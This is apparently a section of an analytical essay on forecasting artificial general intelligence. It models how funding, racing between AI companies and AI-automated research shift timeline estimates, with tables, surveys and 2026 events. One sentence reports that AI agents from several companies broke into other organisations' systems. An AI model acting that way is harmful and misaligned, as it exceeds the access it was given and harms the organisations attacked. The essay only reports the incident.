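Ines, the hypothetical forecaster from the first section, used this formula with p at 0.4. Extra funding helps mainly when present methods suffice, so its effect on a forecast is roughly proportional to p. If a bigger budget would add 10 percentage points to the forecast of someone certain that present methods suffice, it would add about 4 points to hers and about 1 point to the forecast of someone whose p is 0.1.

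Dividing the possibilities into two cases is crude. The modest ideas behind much recent progress count here as part of scaling, because a company can get more of them by hiring more people. The other case involves a missing idea that nobody knows how to get by spending money.

### When a bigger budget helps

Even if present methods suffice, more spending matters only if it might raise a training run's computing power above the amount required. We can illustrate this by applying a tenfold increase in spending to the bell curve from the discussion of Cotra's model, which describes a forecaster's uncertainty about that amount.

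| Median requirement | Standard deviation | Chance with present budget | Chance with ten times the budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 times the budget | 3 orders of magnitude | 16% | 25% |
| 10 times the budget | 1 order of magnitude | 16% | 50% |
| 1,000 times the budget | 1 order of magnitude | 0.1% | 2% |
| Already met | | 100% | 100% |

The median requirement is one standard deviation above the present budget in both of the top rows. Ten times the money covers a third of that distance in the first row and all of it in the second, so the gains are 9 and 34 points. Funding has its largest effect when the requirement seems to lie just above the present budget. With a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, the gain peaks at 38 points when the median requirement is about three times the present budget. With p at 0.4, the gains in the top two rows shrink to 4 and 14 points.

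The effect of the same money looks smaller when measured in years. Effective compute has recently grown almost 11-fold a year, so a company that suddenly spent ten times as much would reach a given level about a year early. If growth slowed to fourfold a year, the company would reach that level about 20 months early.

All these figures assume that ten times the money buys ten times the computing power. One company might manage that, but if every company spends ten times as much and chip production only triples, much of the money goes to higher prices. The 16 percent in the top row then rises to 20 percent instead of 25.

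Companies also have to divide the chips they already own between serving customers and doing research. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Ten brought up this trade-off. One, who had left a leading company, guessed that $100,000 of computing power might be worth $1 million in researchers' salaries. If that is roughly right, a company could speed up its research considerably by turning customers away, without raising its budget.

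### What researchers expected money to do

In 2009, AI researchers who were optimistic about artificial general intelligence (AGI) expected extra funding to make very little difference. *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) reports an assessment by 21 participants at AGI-09, a conference on AGI in Washington. They estimated when AI would reach four milestones: passing a Turing test, doing the schoolwork of a third-grade pupil, producing Nobel-quality science, and exceeding human intelligence. They also estimated how those dates would change if AGI research received $100 billion a year.

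The median participant gave AI a 10 percent chance of passing a Turing test by 2020, 50 percent by 2040 and 90 percent by 2075. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, the extra money moved the dates by only a few years. (A typing error on some of the forms turned the $100 billion into $1 billion, so a few participants may have been judging a much smaller sum.)

*How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) summarises participants' reasons for doubting that more funding would speed up progress. Many thought that AGI needed theoretical breakthroughs from a few dedicated people, and many feared that the money would go to the wrong projects. Several pointed out that well-funded efforts built around a single approach, such as Japan's Fifth Generation computer project, had failed before. Some expected a large budget to slow progress, because researchers would turn to administration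 and making money. The participants stood to gain from more funding, so their doubts were probably sincere.

Twenty-one people at one conference can't tell us much about the field, but their reasoning fits a low p. They had no method they trusted to work at scale. None of the specific techniques on the form, including the neural networks that today's systems are based on, won strong support from more than a few people, and the largest group favoured probability theory. The participants preferred to give modest sums to many groups with different approaches, which makes sense when each approach has a small chance. If ten approaches each have an independent 10 percent chance of being workable, the chance that at least one is workable is 65 percent.

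They were probably right about 2009. If we extend Cotra's price trend back to that year, $100 billion would have bought about 5 × 10^26 operations, roughly as many as the largest training run of 2026 used. Even after a generous allowance for the poorer algorithms of the time, that is equivalent to several times the computation used to train GPT-3. Nobody could have found that many chips in 2009, but the main obstacle was that nobody knew such a model was worth training. By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning about $100 billion a year and had a method to spend it on.

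Later surveys asked about a decade in which the methods did work. In AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, respondents estimated how much less progress the field would have made if one input had been scarcer.

| Change | Median loss of progress |
| --- | --- |
| Computing costs fall 5-fold instead of 20-fold | 60% |
| Half as much progress in algorithms | 50% |
| Half as much work on training data | 50% |
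| Half the funding | 35% |
| Half the researchers' effort | 25% |

The change in computing costs is larger than the others because a dollar ends up buying a quarter as much computing power. That is two halvings, so a 60 percent loss works out to about 37 percent per halving. This is close to the 35 percent loss for half the funding, so respondents seem to have valued money about as highly as the computing power it buys. But half the money would also pay for fewer researchers. If both computing power and research effort had halved, the combined loss would be about 53 percent (1 − 0.63 × 0.75). Respondents may have thought that laboratories would cut less useful spending first, or they may have answered each question by feel.

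The answers also changed between surveys. In 2023 respondents again thought cheap computing mattered most, but algorithms fell from joint second place to near the bottom, alongside researchers' effort. Grace and colleagues received suspiciously many answers of 0 and 100 percent and think some people misunderstood the question. An answer of 100 percent for funding would mean that there would have been no progress with half as much money.

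If the 35 percent figure is right, doubling the budget makes progress about 1.5 times as fast (1/0.65), at least while the methods work.

### Investors have doubts too

Investors supply more money when they expect a return, so their estimate of p affects the budget, which we have so far treated as set from outside. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is an economic model that includes this link. It combines a model of AI development driven by computing power, an account of which work AI automates, and a model of economic growth. Investment is endogenous, meaning that the model derives it from internal conditions, such as the returns from automation, rather than from a separate spending forecast. The model also includes adjustment costs, the extra expense of building up capital quickly, which discourage investors from investing everything at once.

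When investment responds to expected returns, doubt about feasibility lowers both the estimated chance that a training run would succeed and the chance that it gets funded. A training run that costs $300 billion and would earn $1 trillion if it produced AGI breaks even at a 30 percent chance of success. Suppose an investor thinks the run has a 50 percent chance of being large enough, provided that present methods suffice. If the investor puts the probability that they suffice, p, at 0.8, the overall chance of success is 40 percent and the run is worth funding, but if p is 0.4, the chance falls to 20 percent and it isn't. Halving p therefore more than halves the effect of funding, because the investor no longer funds the run.

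Revenue from existing products weakens this effect. A company that earns enough from coding assistants can pay for a larger model even if its investors doubt that the model will lead to AGI. But revenue and investment are hard to separate. A startup founder interviewed by Field and colleagues thought that AI companies needed to raise another $20 billion every year, and that the key was to show revenue growth. If so, a bad year for sales could reduce research budgets both directly and by making it harder to raise money, even if nothing had happened to change p.

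The median forecast from experts on the LEAP panel was that private investment in AI worldwide would double from $130 billion in 2024 to $260 billion in 2030, a fairly slow growth rate of about 12 percent a year. Spending on the largest training runs has probably grown far faster. It could keep outpacing total investment for a while if companies concentrate their money on fewer projects, but not indefinitely.

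### Racing toward something that may be impossible

Competition gives companies both a reason to spend and evidence about p. *Dynamic R&D Competition with Learning* (Malueg and Tsutsui, 1997) models a research race in which firms don't know the project's hazard rate, which is the rate at which success arrives while it hasn't yet happened. As time passes without success, the firms become more pessimistic, invest less and may leave the race.

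A simple case has two possibilities. Either the project is impossible, or each firm succeeds at a rate of 10 percent a year. If p starts at p₀ and n firms have failed for t years, Bayes' rule gives

p = p₀ · e^(−0.1nt) / (p₀ · e^(−0.1nt) + 1 − p₀)

Starting from even odds, p falls like this:

| Years of failure | p, one firm | p, two firms | Yearly rate of success, one firm | Yearly rate of success, two firms |
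| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 5% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 3.8% | 5.4% |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 2.7% | 2.4% |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 1.2% | 0.4% |

Two firms start with twice one firm's chance of success. After ten years without success, their combined chance is slightly lower than a single firm's would be, because two firms' failures are stronger evidence that the project is impossible. Malueg and Tsutsui found something similar for investment. For a given belief about feasibility, more rivals tend to make each firm invest more. But beliefs change at a different speed when there are more firms, so a race with more firms doesn't always have higher investment.

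In this example, competition affects the timing much more than the eventual result. If each firm spends $2 billion a year pursuing a $100 billion prize, it should stop when its expected yearly gain, 0.1 × p × $100 billion, falls to $2 billion, at p = 0.2. A single firm gives up after about 14 years and two firms after about 7. In both cases, the chance that a firm succeeds before then is 37.5 percent.

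That result depends on the firms sharing a method, so that one firm's failure is evidence that the other will fail too. If each firm has its own method, and each method independently has a 50 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 75 percent. So when p is low, another company training the same kind of model on the same kind of data adds little to the chance of success, while a group trying something unusual adds more, even with a small budget.

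### When a rival gets halfway

The example leaves out the steady supply of partial successes that AI companies have had. Choi (1991), in *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty*, showed that a rival's success at an intermediate stage can both discourage and encourage a firm. The firm is less likely to win because it is now behind, but the rival's success also suggests that the project may be easier than feared.

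Which effect is larger depends on how much the firm doubted that the project was feasible. Suppose a firm is six times as likely to reach the intermediate stage if the whole project is feasible as it is if the project isn't, and that falling behind cuts the other firm's chance of winning, if the project is feasible, from one half to one third.

| p before the rival's success | p afterwards | Chance of winning before | Chance of winning afterwards |
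| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.27 | 0.69 | 13% | 23% |
| 0.90 | 0.98 | 45% | 33% |

Being beaten to the intermediate stage is good news for the doubtful firm, which should probably invest more, but only a setback for the confident firm. nostalgebraist suggested that Anthropic followed OpenAI a year later in scaling up reinforcement learning. If so, something like the case in the first row may have happened.

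This kind of learning requires companies to see what their rivals have achieved. Of the 20 researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models that can do AI research for internal use, and a fifth expected a public release. The most common reason for keeping them internal was that a release would help competitors, and the most common counterargument was that companies need the revenue. If companies keep such models to themselves, outside forecasters will have to estimate p from older systems, and insiders' estimates could move well ahead of everyone else's.

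### Racing and slowing down in 2026

People inside the companies describe a race. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that no company or country can easily slow down alone. The signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research, which they said do not yet exist.

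Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the industry to slow down, after AI agents from several companies had broken into other organisations' systems. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI, wins". The public seems closer to Amodei's view. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) reviews five national polls in which between 55 and 77 percent of American adults thought that AI was moving too fast or should slow down, though each poll worded the question differently. Even with public support, a slowdown may be hard to arrange, and one expert in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought it could be harder than the nuclear treaties of the Cold War.

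A race is only weak evidence that its goal is feasible. In the example above, a firm stays in as long as p is greater than its yearly cost divided by the product of the prize and the yearly success rate. With a cost of $50 billion a year, a $10 trillion prize and a success rate of 10 percent a year, the firm keeps racing as long as p is above 0.05. The employees' belief that automated research is close is better evidence, since they can see unreleased models, but people who doubt that it is close had less reason to sign.

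Doubt about feasibility also reduces the expected effect of a slowdown. A limit on the size of training runs would cause the most delay if present methods suffice and the training runs they require will soon be possible. If the field needs a new idea, somebody might find it through small experiments that the limit allows. So a forecaster who doubts feasibility should expect both competition and slowdowns to matter less.

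### Feedback needs the right order

AI that automates AI research can bring general ability forward only if it arrives first. Let R be the year when AI takes over research and G the year when general ability would arrive without any help from it. If research then goes s times as fast, the new date is

R + (G − R)/s

provided that R comes before G. Otherwise the date remains G.

| AI takes over research | General ability without feedback | Research goes 2 times as fast | Research goes 4 times as fast |
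| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2028 | 2036 | 2032 | 2030 |
| 2034 | 2036 | 2035 | Mid-2034 |
| 2040 | 2036 | 2036 | 2036 |

A forecaster therefore needs to know the gap between the two milestones as well as the size of the speed-up. In the middle row, even a fourfold speed-up saves only eighteen months.

In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), researchers surveyed in 2016 gave HLMI an even chance of arriving within 45 years. But their median estimate for when AI would automate the job of AI researcher was 80 years among those educated in Europe, 109 in Asia and 124 in North America. Taken literally, these dates mean that automated researchers would arrive too late to help produce HLMI. The literal reading is doubtful, because questions about occupations, including this one, have always drawn much later dates.

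Most of the people Field and colleagues interviewed in 2025 expected the opposite order. Seventeen of the 25 described AI systems that first become very good at coding, then help with research, and finally run it alone. The sample favours people who take the idea seriously, because the interviewers looked for researchers who had worked on related topics and recruited ten of the 25 through personal contacts and recommendations. University researchers were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the companies. Still, the order looks right so far. AI has improved fastest where a computer can check the answer, and much of AI research is writing code and measuring whether it helped.

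### How strong do people expect the feedback to be?

AI Impacts has asked about an "intelligence explosion" in three surveys, and the medians have hardly changed. These are the answers from 2022 and 2023.

| What happens | Within 2 years of HLMI | Within 30 years of HLMI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technological progress becomes dramatically faster, for example tenfold | 20% | 80% |
| AI is vastly better than people at every profession | 10% | 60% |

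The 2016 results differed only in the bottom-right figure, which was 50 percent. Respondents also judged an argument that feedback could make technological progress more than ten times as fast in under five years once AI does nearly all research and development. In 2022, 33 percent thought the argument likely or quite likely to be broadly correct, 21 percent gave it about even odds, and 46 percent thought it unlikely or quite unlikely.

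These answers can't directly change the forecast date of HLMI, because the questions assume HLMI already exists. They suggest that researchers take strong feedback seriously but don't expect it to be immediate. Oddly, the median answers stayed the same between 2016 and 2023, while the forecast date moved 14 years earlier. Perhaps respondents learned a lot from the chatbots of 2022 and 2023 about what AI could do, but very little about how AI would affect research.

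Feedback could also arrive before HLMI. The pilot survey by METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute, mentioned earlier, put the chance of six years' progress in two at 20 percent among 8 experts and 8 percent among 10 superforecasters. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, forecasters' estimates rose to 18 percent when they assumed that AI outperforms human researchers on projects lasting a month. This is presumably the superforecasters' figure, since the experts' estimate was already 20 percent. If so, the superforecasters thought a threefold acceleration was unlikely even with AI that good. Their answers also imply that they gave such AI at most a 44 percent chance (8/18), because a higher chance would put their overall estimate for acceleration above 8 percent.

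With so few participants, the exact numbers don't mean much. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. That should make a threefold acceleration look more likely than it did in 2025, though people dispute how much of the doubling came from AI.

### Why feedback also widens the forecast

Feedback makes most forecasts less certain as well as earlier. For example, a forecaster might put the probability p that present methods suffice at 0.5, and expect general ability in 2036 if they do and in 2050 if they don't. She then learns that AI could take over research in 2028, but only if present methods suffice. If AI makes research four times faster, the early date moves to 2030 but the late one stays at 2050, so the gap between them grows from 14 years to 20.

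Doubt about the size of the speed-up adds to the spread of dates. Before she considered feedback, the early case meant a single year. With research automated in 2028, it could now mean 2036 if the speed-up is negligible, 2032 if research doubles in speed, or 2030 if it quadruples.

Feedback could instead narrow the range in one case, where present methods are good enough to automate AI research but not to produce general ability. Large numbers of artificial researchers could then look for the missing idea. This might help a great deal, whereas funding and competition do little when the field needs a new idea. If the idea would otherwise take until 2050, and the search goes twice as fast from 2028, it arrives in 2039. That saves eleven years, compared with four years from the same speed-up in the early case.

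How much automated research would help depends on what kind of idea is missing. If it is a variation on a known training method, automated researchers will probably find it. An idea that starts with noticing that everyone has been measuring the wrong thing would be harder for them to find. METR received useless tests designed by AI, which is some evidence that current systems are weak at this kind of work.

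### Which driver matters most

A rough calculation shows how the ranking changes with p. Let the chance of AGI within ten years be 50 percent if present methods suffice and 10 percent if they don't. The changes below are illustrative guesses.

- Spending rises tenfold. If present methods suffice, the chance goes from 50 to 63 percent, using the standard deviation of three orders of magnitude. Otherwise it goes from 10 to 11 percent.
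- A sixth company joins five equal rivals, which raises the rate of success by a fifth.
- AI takes over research after five years and doubles its speed, so the field does 15 years' work in ten. If present methods don't suffice, this happens only half the time.

Except in the top row, the table shows how many percentage points each change adds to the forecast. The top row shows the average distance, up or down, that the forecast would move if the forecaster learned for certain whether present methods suffice.

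| | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learning whether present methods suffice | 7 | 20 | 7 |
| Feedback | 4 | 8 | 13 |
| Tenfold spending | 2 | 7 | 12 |
| One more competitor | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Forecast before any change | 14% | 30% | 46% |

When p is low, none of the drivers has much effect, and the forecaster should watch for evidence about feasibility. Feedback matters next most because it might help to find the missing idea. The competition row understates the value of a rival with a different method, which could be the most useful addition. When p is near one half, feasibility matters more than twice as much as anything else, so a convincing demonstration that AI can learn on the job, for example, would matter more than news of another giant data centre.

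When p is high, feedback and funding matter most, and their order depends on the assumptions. If the requirement is almost certainly within one or two orders of magnitude, tenfold spending adds about 31 points at a p of 0.9, far more than feedback does. If AI masters research only when it masters everything else, feedback adds nothing. Competition stays last in this example because five companies are already racing. If there were only one, a second would double the rate of success and add about 23 points.

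The calculation also helps explain why informed people react differently to the same announcement. When a company doubles its training budget, someone who shares the AAAI respondents' doubts about scaling, with a p of perhaps 0.2, should raise this ten-year forecast by about 1 point. Someone with a p of 0.9 should raise it by nearly 4.
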